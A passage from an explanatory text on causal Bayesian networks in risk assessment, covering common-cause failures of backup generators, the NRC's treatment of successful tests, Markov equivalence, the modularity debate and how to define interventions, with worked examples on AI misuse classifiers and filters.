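The alpha factors pool failures from every cause. If A failed because somebody followed the wrong procedure, α2 still reflects design errors, worn parts and floods. Kelly, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment*, propose replacing the model with a Bayesian network that has the causes as variables. In their example, nine causes each have an arrow to both generators. Full probability tables would need 512 rows per generator, so they assume that each cause acts independently of the others and need only one number per cause. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative.

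| Cause | Chance that it is present | Chance that it makes a generator fail | Chance that B fails, given that A failed and the cause is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design error | 0.59% | 0.44% | 0.95% |
| Fault internal to the component | 1.5% | 0.37% | 0.87% |
| Inadequate procedure | 0.40% | 0.33% | 0.84% |
| Accidental action | 0.14% | 0.17% | 0.68% |
| Failure of a supporting component | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.62% |

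A generator's failure probability is 0.51% when nothing is known. It falls to 0.49% if all nine causes are absent, which leaves only causes that the network does not name, and B's probability rises to about 3% if A has failed and all nine are present. Kelly and colleagues compare the table with the older approach, which allows only two answers. They set these at 3% for a cause that may be shared and 0.49% for one that is not, and conclude that the network gives more precise estimates. However, the 3% is the network's own figure for a plant with all nine causes present, not an estimate from failure records, so the comparison illustrates the method but does not test it.

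Their numbers also imply much weaker shared causes than the alpha factors do. One can calculate from the full table that if an analyst learned that A had failed, but not why, B's probability of failure would rise by only about 2% of its value. In the pair with α2 = 2%, the same information triples it. Almost all of the increase in the last column comes from knowing that the cause is present. To use such a network, an analyst has to know how often each cause is present at plants where nothing has failed. Failure records alone cannot supply this, and Kelly and colleagues suggest looking in the plants' records of problems and repairs.

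A more modest remedy is to keep the alpha-factor model but calculate separate factors for each type of cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (2026), in response to industry complaints that the pooled factors count causes that played no part in the event. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the pooled α2 is 1.07%, but it is 1.52% for design causes and 3.47% for environmental ones. Separating the causes can therefore raise a plant's estimated risk as well as lower it.

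The NRC's handbook generally advises against using these factors. The database sorts causes into five groups, and all but the design group correspond poorly to the lapses that inspectors find. The "human" group, for example, combines lapses in maintenance, procedures and management oversight. The estimates also mix data from dissimilar components, and the supply of data is shrinking. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events in the five years from 1997 to 2001 and 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020.

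### Whether a successful test clears the other generator

When inspectors find a lapse at a plant, the NRC estimates how much it raised the risk of core damage and uses the estimate in deciding how to respond. If the lapse broke one generator, the higher failure probability of the others often accounts for much of the estimated increase. Plant owners have therefore tried hard to show that a failure could not have spread, often by running the other generators successfully. The NRC refuses to give credit for such tests. Its 2018 *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* largely defends this position.

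In one of its cases, a generator failed to start in a monthly test because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel linkage. Workers had painted that generator just after the previous test and had not recently painted the other one. The NRC identified the cause as a failure to check that equipment still worked after maintenance, a duty that applied to both generators, though an owner might reasonably call the fault isolated. With a different schedule, workers might have painted both. In another case, one of five generators leaked oil because somebody had left a plastic shipping plug where a metal cap belonged. The other four had metal caps, but the NRC blamed the purchasing and inspection of parts, which could have gone wrong for any of them.

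Owners also argue that even when the other generators show the same damage, it may be progressing too slowly to make them fail during an emergency. The NRC replies that this argument covers only the damage inspectors happened to see, and that the same lapse could cause a different part to fail in another generator.

The NRC has two further reasons for ignoring a successful test. Its method counts failures but not successes, because an assessment that counted every success would assign zero risk to any event that did not end in core damage. The NRC also points out that the other generator will probably work even if the lapse did raise its failure probability, so a successful test cannot rule out that increase.

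The maintenance network supports the NRC on that last point. After A fails, the chance that maintenance is poor is 21.6%. If B then passes a test, that chance falls only to 19.9%, because a generator at a badly maintained plant still works 89.2% of the time. B's failure probability falls from 2.96% to 2.79%. B would have to pass about 25 tests in a row, with no change in maintenance, before the chance of poor maintenance returned to its original 2%.

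A successful test is much stronger evidence against a cause that acts every time than against an intermittent one. If contaminated fuel from a shared tank is suspected of stopping A and would certainly stop B, one successful run of B on the same fuel rules it out. The NRC's position that a successful test does not reduce the potential for common-cause failure at all is therefore nearly right for intermittent causes but wrong for those that act every time. The argument about zero risk counts against giving full credit for a success, but not against giving partial credit. The agency could reply that it is judging the lapse by what the lapse might have caused, rather than estimating B's present condition.

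Operators deciding whether to keep a reactor running do need to know B's present condition, and software for that purpose treats the test differently. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) describe a live risk monitor made by their company, RiskSpectrum, in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*. When a user reports a breakdown that might have a shared cause, the monitor raises the failure probabilities of related components. If the user then records a successful test of those components, the monitor cancels the increase. The monitor therefore gives the test full credit, while the NRC's assessment gives it none and the maintenance network would give it a little.

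### Importance measures when failures share causes

Risk reduction worth, the ranking measure from fault trees, compares the normal risk with the risk when a component cannot fail. Its counterpart, risk achievement worth, is the risk when the component is certain to fail, divided by the normal risk. In a fault tree with independent events, each measure has a single value. When failures can share a cause, "A has failed" can mean several things, and Bäckström and colleagues describe three settings that software can offer. The three settings give very different results for the pair of generators, whose normal risk is 0.0296%.

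| Setting | What happens to B | Probability that both are lost | Risk achievement worth of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CCF | Its failure probability stays at Qt | 1% | 34 |
| Conditional CCF | Its failure probability rises, because A's failure is evidence of a shared cause | 2.98% | 101 |
| Full CCF | It fails too, because every shared failure involving A occurs | 100% | 3,378 |

"No CCF" corresponds to intervening on A alone, and "Conditional CCF" to observing that A failed. "Full CCF" assumes the worst about the cause. Bäckström and colleagues consider it suitable for removing a whole system or group of components, when the analyst wants to be sure that nothing in the group still works. They suggest the conditional setting for a single component, and say that a fire in a room needs no common-cause treatment. Their software lets the analyst choose separately for each type of group, so a ranking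 of components can depend on a setting that the final table may not show.

Risk reduction worth has the same problem. An overhaul that eliminated A's own faults but left the shared causes would reduce the risk from 0.0296% to 0.02%, a risk reduction worth of 1.5. Eliminating the shared causes but leaving each generator's own faults would reduce the risk to 0.0096%, a worth of 3.1. If A could not fail for any reason, the risk would be zero and the risk reduction worth would be infinite. To use the measure as the benefit of an improvement, the analyst has to specify which of A's failures the improvement would prevent.

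### Two AI filters

The same choice arises when an AI developer uses two filters in sequence, so that a malicious request succeeds only if both miss it. Suppose each filter misses 5% of malicious requests. If the misses were independent, 0.25% would get past both. But suppose the developer trained both filters on similar examples, so they tend to miss the same requests and 2% get past both.

A tester then finds a malicious request that the first filter missed. The probability that the second also misses it is 0.02 / 0.05 = 40%. The 5% figure would be much too low here, because the first filter's failure is evidence that the request is hard to recognise.

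If the developer instead takes the first filter offline for an hour to install a scheduled update, every request goes to the second filter alone, which misses 5% of malicious ones. The requests that arrive in that hour are no harder to recognise than usual, so the 40% miss rate does not apply. The share of malicious requests that succeed rises from 2% to 5%. The first filter therefore prevents 3 percentage points of misuse. Treating the filters as independent would give 4.75.

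The second filter's miss rate also depends on the reason for the update. If the developer takes the first filter offline because attackers have found a wording that gets past it, some incoming requests probably use that wording, and the second filter is likely to miss more than 5%. The developer can test the second filter on the known wording. If that filter always gives the same result for the same text, one test shows whether it catches that text, but attackers may find another wording that exploits the same weakness in both filters.

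## Checking which arrows can be read as causes

Deleting the arrows into a safeguard gives the safeguard's effect only if the network's arrows run from causes to effects, and in many networks some do not. Gansch and colleagues explain that the arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network only fix the order in which the analyst multiplies the probability tables, and the analyst can choose any order.

### One set of records, several networks

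Suppose that an analyst has a year of records from 1,000 of the invented developers, half of which have the safeguard S.

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With S | 9 | 491 | 500 |
| Without S | 42 | 458 | 500 |
| Total | 51 | 949 | 1,000 |

The analyst could draw the arrow from S to harm, Y, or from Y to S, and both networks would reproduce the records exactly. With S → Y, the table for S holds 50%, and the table for Y holds 1.8% with S and 8.4% without. With Y → S, the table for Y holds 5.1%, and the table for S holds 9/51 = 17.6% for developers that suffered harm and 491/949 = 51.7% for the others. The chance that a developer has S and suffers harm, for example, is 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.009 in the first network and 0.051 × 0.176 = 0.009 in the second.

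The two networks give different predictions only when somebody sets S. With S → Y, giving every developer the safeguard lowers the risk to 1.8%. With Y → S, setting S deletes the only arrow, so the risk stays at 5.1%. Both figures are wrong. The network in which carefulness causes both S and harm fits the same records and gives a risk of 3%.

Networks are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences between their variables. We cannot use those independences to distinguish equivalent networks, however many records we collect from an undisturbed system. Two networks are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables, regardless of arrow direction, and have the same colliders. A collider here is a variable with arrows from two parents that are not linked to each other.

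Ni, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Causal Structural Modeling of Survey Questionnaires via a Bootstrapped Ordinal Bayesian Network Approach*, work through the case of three variables, for which 25 networks are possible. Suppose that high blood pressure causes heart attacks, that heart attacks cause deaths, and that blood pressure affects death in no other way. In the records, all three will go together, but blood pressure will carry no further information about death once we know whether the patient had a heart attack. Tests for such patterns rule out 22 of the 25 networks. The three that remain are the true chain, the same chain reversed (death causes heart attacks, which cause high blood pressure), and a network in which heart attacks cause both death and high blood pressure. Even with an infinite sample, the tests could not tell these three apart. Such tests can single out only four of the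 25 networks, the one without arrows and the three that consist of a single collider.

The misuse-classifier network links every pair of its variables, so it implies no independence that could be tested against the records. The arrows can be directed in six ways without making a loop, and all six fit the records equally well. They lead to three different estimates of the classifier's effect.

| Parents of the classifier | Number of networks | Risk if every deployment had one | Risk if none had one | Apparent effect |
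|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 1 | 3.1% | 7.4% | Risk falls by 58% |
| None | 2 | 5.6% | 2.9% | Risk almost doubles |
| Misuse, alone or with hazard | 3 | 4.0% | 4.0% | None |

The estimate depends only on which variables are the classifier's parents. For an intervention on one variable, the truncated product formula averages the risk over the values of that variable's parents, weighted by how common those values are overall. Arrows elsewhere in the network can point the wrong way without changing the estimate, as long as the tables still fit the records. An analyst estimating the effect of one safeguard can therefore concentrate on the arrows that touch it.

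### What makes a network causal

A causal Bayesian network gives the right probabilities both for the undisturbed system and under every possible intervention. Pearl's definition requires that when an intervention fixes any set of variables at any values, those variables take those values with certainty, every other variable keeps its conditional probability table, and the independences implied by the graph still hold.

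An outsider can leave each of the classifier network's three variables alone, set it to yes, or set it to no. That makes 27 combinations, and all but the one that leaves every variable alone are interventions. The network's seven probabilities have to give the right result for all 26 interventions, and those of a network with ten yes/no variables have to do so for 59,048.

Much of a graph's causal content comes from the arrows the analyst leaves out. *Causal Inference* (2025) presents the same kind of graph as a plain diagram, a probability model and a causal model. In the causal model, an arrow means only that a direct effect is possible, while a missing arrow means there is none.

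If a network leaves out a common cause of two of its variables, its arrows usually can't all be read as causes. Leaving out a cause of only one variable does no harm, because that variable's probabilities already reflect its influence. D'Souza and Cheng (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning for Risk Informed Decision Making in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, simulated a plant in which harsh operating conditions make both a pump and the whole system more likely to fail. An analyst who left out those conditions would conclude that a pump failure raises the risk of system failure by 37 percentage points, when the true increase in the simulation is 15.

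The causal Markov condition is the assumption that once a variable's direct causes are fixed, the variable is independent of everything it does not influence. In the maintenance example, it means that once we know the quality of maintenance, knowing that one generator failed doesn't help predict whether the other did. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, objects that a single chance event can determine whether a cause produces both of its effects. Her example is a factory that makes a chemical and, whenever it does, also makes a pollutant. Suppose the process works on 80% of the days the factory runs. A network with an arrow from the factory to each product, and no link between the products, implies that both appear on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of those days. In fact both appear on 80%, because they are always produced together.

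The same error can inflate an estimate of protection. Suppose a program detects 80% of malicious requests and, when it detects one, blocks it and alerts a human reviewer in the same step. A network that treats the block and the alert as independent, each with an 80% chance, would give a 96% chance that a malicious request triggers at least one of them. The true figure is 80%, because the program neither blocks nor reports the requests it misses.

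Modularity is the assumption that setting one variable leaves every other variable's table unchanged. The truncated product formula also relies on this assumption. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that ordinary machines violate it. In her toaster example, a lever moves the rack and also breaks the heating circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but a bolt joins the two, so nothing can move the rack without moving the lever while the toaster is intact. She also imagines a mechanism sealed in a vacuum, so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing all of them.

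Some safeguards cannot be changed separately. If a vendor sells a classifier, activity logs and identity checks only as a package, a customer cannot add the classifier without also changing the identity checks. P(Y | do(classifier)) then describes the result of an action that no customer can take, so the analyst should estimate the effect of the package.

### Kinds of arrow in risk networks

Risk networks mix arrows that mean quite different things, and the diagram rarely marks the difference.

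| Kind of arrow | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Low light → a camera misses an object | Changing the parent alone changes how often the child occurs |
| Definition | Both generators down → no backup power | The meaning of the words settles the child's value once the parents' values are known |
| Indicator | Quality of security → audit result | Somebody could change the child, for instance by coaching, without changing the parent |
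| Learned from data | Any arrow that a program drew | The program's output is the only reason for the direction |
| Convenience | Incident → missing classifier | The person who drew it says that the numbers were easier to get that way round |

Of these, only a mechanism is something we can rely on when intervening without further thought. In Gansch's camera example, changing the light changes how many objects the software misses, but editing the software's output does not change the light.

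Fault-tree gates are definitions. Following one from parents to child is safe, since setting both generators to "failed" correctly produces a loss of backup power. Setting the child directly is not safe, because people can restore backup power only by repairing a generator or bringing in another, and the remaining risk depends on which they do. Composite scores have the same problem. A company whose "security maturity" is the number of controls in place can raise it from three to four by installing a classifier or by writing a policy document, but a network with an arrow from maturity to harm predicts the same effect on harm for both. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)* (Berrie, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) is a guide to drawing and interpreting associations that hold by definition, which it calls tautological.

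Some fault-tree nodes don't represent anything that someone could change. In the driving example, the fault tree has a node for each sensor's "insufficiency", which only holds the probability that difficult conditions defeat the sensor. Gansch and colleagues removed these nodes from the causal network and moved the probabilities into the sensors' own tables. An arrow drawn as a gate may also not behave like one in the data. In D'Souza and Cheng's fault tree, a pump failure always makes the system fail, but in their simulated data the system fails only 42% of the time when the pump is down.

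Drawing an indicator's arrow backwards gives wrong estimates of what an intervention would do. Suppose that 60% of companies have strong security. Strong companies pass an audit 90% of the time and suffer a breach in 2% of years, while weak ones pass 30% of the time and suffer a breach in 10% of years. The breach rate is then 3.5% among companies that pass, 8.6% among those that fail, and 5.2% overall. If a consultant coached every company to pass without improving its security, the rate would stay at 5.2%, as a network with arrows from security to both audit result and breaches correctly predicts. But an auditor, who reasons from the result to the company's security, might draw the first arrow from audit result to security. Setting the audit result to "pass" in that network gives 3.5%. The two networks are Markov equivalent, so nobody could find the mistake from audit and breach records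 alone. A benchmark score is the same kind of indicator of an AI model's abilities.

The cause behind an indicator is often hidden as well. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* gives the example of depression as an unobserved common cause of fear and loathing. If all three are yes/no variables, the network needs five probabilities, but records of fear and loathing supply only three independent frequencies. Infinitely many sets of probabilities therefore fit equally well, even though the analyst knows which way the arrows point. The paper argues that data from interventions can, under the right conditions, identify the correct set.

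Programs that learn a network from data often return a single diagram, although several may fit equally well. Ni and colleagues warn against reading causes off such a diagram. Their own method avoids this problem by using the order of the answers in a questionnaire, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", together with a particular model of how such answers arise, so it helps only if that model is right. It also reruns the search on resampled data to show how uncertain each arrow is.

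Another way to choose between networks is to prefer the simplest one that fits the data. *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, a forum post, builds two networks for rain, a sprinkler, a wet pavement and a slippery one by adding the variables in different orders. Starting with rain gives a sensible network with eight probabilities. Starting with the wet pavement gives nine probabilities and arrows from wetness to rain. Both reproduce the records, but the second, read causally, implies that keeping the pavement dry with a tarpaulin makes rain less likely. A commenter argues that the data already favour the first network because it needs fewer probabilities. The argument works in this example because rain and the sprinkler are independent, and the second network can reproduce that independence only if its probabilities happen to cancel out. The assumption that no such coincidences occur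 is called faithfulness. Another commenter objects that a world could have the same probabilities but different causes.

Safeguards make faithfulness a risky assumption, because people install them to cancel a hazard. Suppose that half of all deployments are high-hazard, and that 90% of these have a classifier, against 10% of the others. Serious misuse strikes 2% of deployments with a classifier. Without one, it strikes 20% of high-hazard deployments and 4% of the others. Both groups then suffer misuse at the same overall rate:

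High-hazard: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Other: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 4% = 3.8%

A program that infers arrows from independences would find that hazard and misuse are unrelated and that the classifier is related to both. The only three-variable network with that pattern has arrows from hazard and misuse into the classifier, so the program would output a network in which the classifier has no effect on misuse. But the risk would be 12% if no deployment had a classifier and 2% if every deployment had one.

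Arrows drawn from expert opinion can follow the order that is easiest for the expert to assess rather than the order of cause and effect. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, describe how analysts build an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions. The analyst puts the variables in some order and asks which earlier variables bear on each one, so every arrow runs from earlier to later. An expert who remembers how many past incidents involved a missing classifier, but not how often a missing classifier led to an incident, will want to put incidents first, and the arrow will then run from the incident to the missing classifier.

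Such a diagram can have an arrow where there is no direct cause. In one of Heckerman and Shachter's examples, a doctor recommends a treatment, which works only if the patient takes it. If an unrecorded gene affects both whether patients follow advice and whether they recover, the recommendation carries information about recovery among patients who took the treatment, so the diagram needs an arrow from recommendation to recovery. A diagram can also lack an arrow where there is a cause. Someone who bets on a fair coin has an even chance of winning with either heads or tails, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win, although on any given toss the bet determines whether that person wins.

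An analyst can use Bayes' theorem to reverse an arrow drawn for convenience and still keep the same joint distribution. In general, though, each of the two variables then gains the other's parents, which makes the probability tables larger.

### Checking the arrows around a safeguard

The analyst checks the safeguard against every other variable in the network. For each arrow into or out of the safeguard, the analyst asks whether the child would change if somebody set the parent by hand and did nothing else. If not, the arrow does not represent a cause, and the analyst should ask the same question with the two variables swapped. The same question applies to variables with no arrow to or from the safeguard, because a missing arrow is also a causal claim.

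| Pair | Question | What to do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard → classifier | If a company opened its model to anonymous users, would it become more likely to install a classifier? | Keep the arrow and average over hazard |
| Classifier → misuse | If somebody switched off the classifier in deployments chosen by lottery, would misuse rise? | Keep the arrow, since this is the effect to estimate |
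| Classifier → audit result | If somebody removed the classifier, would the company be more likely to fail its audit? | Keep the arrow, and do not hold the audit result fixed when estimating the effect |
| Classifier and number of users, no arrow | If somebody installed a classifier, would some users leave? | Add an arrow from classifier to number of users |

Dates help determine which way an arrow points. If an inspector rated a deployment's hazard after the company installed its classifier, the rating may already reflect the classifier. If so, averaging over the rating as though it were a cause of having the classifier removes part of the effect. The analyst should use a rating from before installation.

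These questions still miss common causes that the diagram leaves out. To find those, the analyst asks the people who chose to install a classifier why they did so, and adds to the diagram any reason that also affects misuse other than through the classifier. The analyst can also partly check for missing causes in the records. If companies with a misuse classifier also lose fewer laptops to theft, which a classifier cannot prevent, then they differ from other companies in some other way.

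### Starting from the graph or from the decision

Theorists disagree about how much causal structure an analyst should assert before estimating anything. In Pearl's tradition, the natural approach is to start from a causal graph. To assess a proposed rule that every deployment must have a classifier, an analyst would first draw the causes of misuse as completely as possible, then compute the rule's effect. This is worthwhile when there are many safeguards to compare, because one graph serves for all of them. The graph also shows which common causes the analyst has to measure, but the analyst must defend every missing arrow that the calculation relies on.

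In *Beware of the DAG!*, Philip Dawid (2010) thinks that this approach makes causal conclusions look easier than they are. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of arrows without loops.) Drawing the independences in observed data as arrows does not make them causal facts, and he wants analysts to keep the formal causal language separate from their intuitions about causes. His alternative, in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), adds an indicator to the model for the regime under which the data arise. For the proposed rule, the indicator would have three values: companies choose for themselves, every company must have a classifier, or no company may have one. The indicator has no probability, because the regulator chooses it. Causal assumptions then become statements that certain probabilities are the same in every regime. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*,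 Dawid (2024) surveys the meanings that people give to causal graphs and concludes that a graph with such indicators as extra nodes is the cleanest.

The indicator works like the switch that Pearl adds to a network, and Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, regards the two frameworks as compatible in many respects. But the analyst has less to prove in Dawid's version. For the classifier rule, the analyst needs only the two equalities from the original classifier example, namely that the rule changes neither the mix of hazards nor the four risks in the table. It does not matter whether hazard causes companies to install classifiers or is only correlated with installation because of something else. An analyst who follows Dawid would write these two assumptions next to the estimate, where a reader can dispute them.

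Heckerman and Shachter also start from the decision, but they define cause in terms of it. A variable is responsive to a decision if, in some possible state of the world, it would turn out differently under different choices. They object that Pearl takes the idea of a clean intervention for granted, although recognising one requires causal knowledge. For example, giving somebody money and telling them it is stolen makes them wealthier, but it may also affect their happiness directly, so it is a poor test of whether wealth makes people happy.

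Heckerman and Shachter's test for a clean intervention is a question that a decision maker can answer. If our decision made no difference to whether the classifier is in place, would it also make no difference to misuse? In their medical example, paying a patient a small sum to take a drug passes the test, but a large sum might fail it, because the patient could spend the money on better health care. A small grant for classifiers probably affects misuse only through the classifiers, while a large one might also pay for a security engineer. An analyst who follows Heckerman and Shachter would put the grant or the rule into the model as a decision and apply this test to it. The rest of the network needs less scrutiny. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman, 2013; written in 1995) argues that a decision maker can reason about cause locally, without a causal explanation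 for every association in the model.

For a single safeguard, the decision-first approaches seem preferable because they require fewer assumptions and connect the estimate to an action someone will actually take. The analyst still has to find the common causes, and a graph is a good tool for that.

The dispute about modularity and the Markov condition is over whether any general method can be trusted. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that anyone who believes that causes are means of manipulating their effects must accept the condition. Roughly, they argue that when a variable's direct causes are held fixed, its remaining variation comes from influences of its own, which act on it much as an intervention would. Any other variable that moved with it would be responding to something like an intervention, and so would be its effect.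 Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, add that violations would require spontaneous correlations, which hardly anybody expects.

Cartwright's factory directly challenges the argument because the chance that decides whether the process works affects more than the chemical. Cartwright (2002) rejects each part of the argument in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, concede gaps in their original version and reconstruct it, but doubt that the condition fails as often as she thinks. Cartwright (2006) replies in *From metaphysics to method* that the proof is invalid and that its premise is about a kind of test. In her view, any relation that passes the test is causal, but a causal relation need not be testable in that way.

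The difference matters in practice when, for example, two filters still tend to miss the same requests after the analyst has accounted for every recorded feature of a request. Someone persuaded by Hausman and Woodward would look for a missing common cause, such as shared training data. Someone persuaded by Cartwright would also consider that one chance event might produce both misses, and would model them as a single variable. Searching for a shared cause first seems sensible, because an engineer may be able to remove it. But the analyst should not assume that the misses are independent while the search is unfinished.

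Cartwright's position also allows evidence that a strict reading of modularity might exclude. Suppose a new rule requires both a classifier and a security officer, and misuse falls by 5 percentage points. Nobody has changed the classifier alone, but if the officer accounts for 1 point of the drop and the two do not affect each other's work, the classifier accounts for the other 4. Cartwright points out that this inference requires no more background knowledge than the clean case, in which the analyst must know that the other contribution is zero.

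## Saying exactly what is changed and compared with what

Before estimating "the effect of the classifier", the analyst has to specify an action, a population and a baseline, which is the situation to compare with the safeguarded one. The effect depends on these choices, even when the network has the right arrows.

### The action and the baseline

In the misuse-classifier example, "every deployment has a classifier" could mean that the classifiers work, that companies have installed them, or that a regulator has required them. Suppose that 10% of installed classifiers are misconfigured, whatever the hazard, and give no protection. The risks of 8% and 1% in the original table describe installed classifiers, so they already include these failures. The risk with a working classifier, w, is therefore lower. Solving 0.9 × w + 0.1 × 20% = 8% gives w = 6.7% for high-hazard deployments, and the same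 calculation gives 0.9% for the others.

A mandate does not put a classifier on every deployment, because some companies ignore it or get exemptions. Suppose that 90% of deployments have a classifier after the mandate, and that the other 10% are representative of all deployments. The risk is then 0.9 × 3.1% + 0.1 × 7.4% = 3.5%.

| Action | Resulting risk | Cut compared with no classifiers (7.4%) | Cut compared with today's mix (4.0%) |
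|---|---|---|---|
| Every deployment has a working classifier | 2.6% | 65% | 35% |
| Every deployment has an installed classifier | 3.1% | 58% | 23% |
| A mandate leaves 90% of deployments with a classifier | 3.5% | 52% | 12% |

All six percentages are correct. A vendor might prefer to quote the 65%, but a regulator can expect only the 12% from the mandate. The two baselines give such different results because 41% of deployments already have a classifier. Those classifiers have already lowered the risk from 7.4% to 4.0%, and that reduction can't be attributed to a new rule.

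Epidemiologists use the term preventable fraction for the cut that universal use would achieve compared with today's mix. Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, define it as the number of cases that treating everyone would prevent, divided by the number of cases observed. In the notation used here,

preventable fraction = (P(Y) − P(Y | do(S))) / P(Y) = (4.02 − 3.10) / 4.02 = 23%

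Today's mix is the wrong baseline if companies would have installed more classifiers anyway. Suppose a rule takes effect in two years, and by then 60% of the deployments that are not high-hazard would have had a classifier even without the rule, up from 20% today. The risk without the rule would be 3.7%, and universal installation would cut it by 17%.

The action should also be one that somebody could carry out. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, a study of Nigeria, calls the complete elimination of a risk factor unrealistic, and also estimates the effect of a change that previous evidence suggests the country could achieve. It uses four kinds of target from the epidemiologists Murray and Lopez: the lowest risk that is theoretically possible, the lowest that is plausible, a feasible level that some population has already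 reached, and a level that cost-effective measures would reach. Using a classifier in every deployment is a theoretical target, while 90% coverage would be a feasible one if a comparable industry had already reached it.

### The population

The classifier's effect also depends on which deployments the analyst averages over.

| Population | Risk without a classifier | Risk with a classifier | Cut in percentage points | Cut in percent |
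|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deployments | 7.40% | 3.10% | 4.30 | 58% |
| Deployments that have one today | 13.85% | 5.61% | 8.24 | 60% |
| Deployments that lack one today | 2.92% | 1.36% | 1.56 | 53% |

The percentage cuts in risk are similar, but the classifier reduces risk by five times as many percentage points in deployments that already have one as it would in the rest. The effect on deployments without a classifier is relevant to a new mandate, while the effect on those with one is relevant to a proposal to abolish classifiers.

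The mandate with 90% coverage does nothing for high-hazard deployments because 90% of them already have a classifier, so the whole gain of 0.5 points comes from the others. A rule for high-hazard deployments alone would require only 3% of all deployments to install a classifier and would lower the overall risk to 3.7%. A universal rule would require 59% to install one and would lower the risk to 3.1%. The narrow rule prevents nearly eight times as much misuse per new classifier as the universal rule.

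Gonçalves and Suzuki prove that the correct weights for combining results from separate groups are the groups' shares of the cases, which here are incidents. Universal use of the safeguard would prevent 13% of today's incidents in high-hazard deployments and 44% in the others. High-hazard deployments suffer 69% of the incidents, so the overall reduction is 0.69 × 13% + 0.31 × 44%, or 23%. Weighting by the groups' shares of all deployments, 30% and 70%, would wrongly give 35%. Gonçalves and Suzuki also recommend reporting the groups separately, since readers can't tell from an overall figure whether one group would gain little.

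### Perfect and imperfect interventions

The do(S) calculation describes a perfect intervention, which cuts the classifier off from its parents completely. Few real actions are so precise. Eaton and Murphy's *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions* describes several looser kinds, drawn mostly from biology. Disabling a gene comes close to a perfect intervention, but adding a chemical to a cell usually does not. These kinds of intervention differ in how they change the safeguard's probability table.

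| Kind of intervention | Example | High-hazard deployments with a classifier | Other deployments with a classifier | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Companies choose for themselves | 90% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Perfect | Every deployment gets a classifier | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Stochastic: sets a probability instead of a value | 90% of deployments end up with one, whatever their hazard | 90% | 90% | 3.5% |
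| Unreliable: sometimes fails, leaving the old table in force | The regulator enforces the rule in 90% of deployments, and the rest choose as before | 99% | 92% | 3.2% |
| Soft: makes one value more likely | A subsidy persuades half of the companies that lack a classifier | 95% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Mechanism change: replaces the table, but the parents still matter | A rule covers high-hazard deployments only | 100% | 20% | 3.7% |

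An imperfect intervention is any action that changes the variable's table without cutting the variable off from its parents. The last three rows are all imperfect interventions. *Hybrid Bayesian network discovery with latent variables by scoring multiple interventions* (2021) explains that a perfect intervention changes the diagram, while an imperfect one changes only the numbers.

The table also shows that "a mandate that reaches 90%" is ambiguous. If 90% of deployments end up with a classifier, the risk is 3.5%. If the regulator enforces the rule in 90% and the other 10% behave as they do today, the risk is 3.2%, because some of that 10% already have one.

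An uncertain intervention is one whose targets nobody knows for sure. Eaton and Murphy note that an action that affects many variables is sometimes called a "fat hand". A new safety law, for example, might change only how many companies have classifiers, or it might also change how they log requests and whom they hire. Eaton and Murphy's method adds a node for the action, lets it point to any variable, and uses data from before and after to work out which tables changed. In simulations with five variables it recovered the right arrows, but it needed more data than when the targets were known, and the largest samples had 2,000 cases from each condition. Records of serious AI incidents are unlikely to include that many cases, so the analyst will usually have to ask people what else the law made them do.

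Even a routine action can change several things. Yu and Smith (2021), in *Causal Algebras on Chain Event Graphs with Informed Missingness for System Failure*, point out that scheduled maintenance affects both how long equipment lasts and which defects it is likely to develop. New components also fail more often at first than after a settling-in period, so replacing a working part can raise the risk for a while. A yes/no node for "repaired" combines three kinds of remedy that Yu, Smith and Nichols (2020) distinguish in *Bayesian Learning of Causal Relationships for System Reliability*. A perfect remedy corrects the root cause, an imperfect remedy fixes only later faults in the chain, and a remedy is uncertain while engineers can't yet tell which of the two it is.

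A safeguard variable, such as a "security maturity" score, can combine things that have different effects. A standard example of this kind of variable is total cholesterol, which *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) uses to examine when an action counts as an intervention. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which is associated with a lower risk. The effect of "raising total cholesterol" therefore depends on which of the two goes up. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, the philosopher Zili Dong proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify that effect.

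"Install a classifier" may not say exactly what is changed. Suppose that half of today's classifiers in each group are strict and half are lenient. In high-hazard deployments, the misuse rate is 4% with a strict classifier and 12% with a lenient one. In the others, the rates are 0.5% and 1.5%. The averages are 8% and 1%, as before. If companies that install a classifier only because of a mandate all choose the lenient kind, which annoys fewer customers, universal installation lowers the risk to 3.5% instead of 3.1%. Both the mandate and the variable in the network need to specify how strict the classifier must be.

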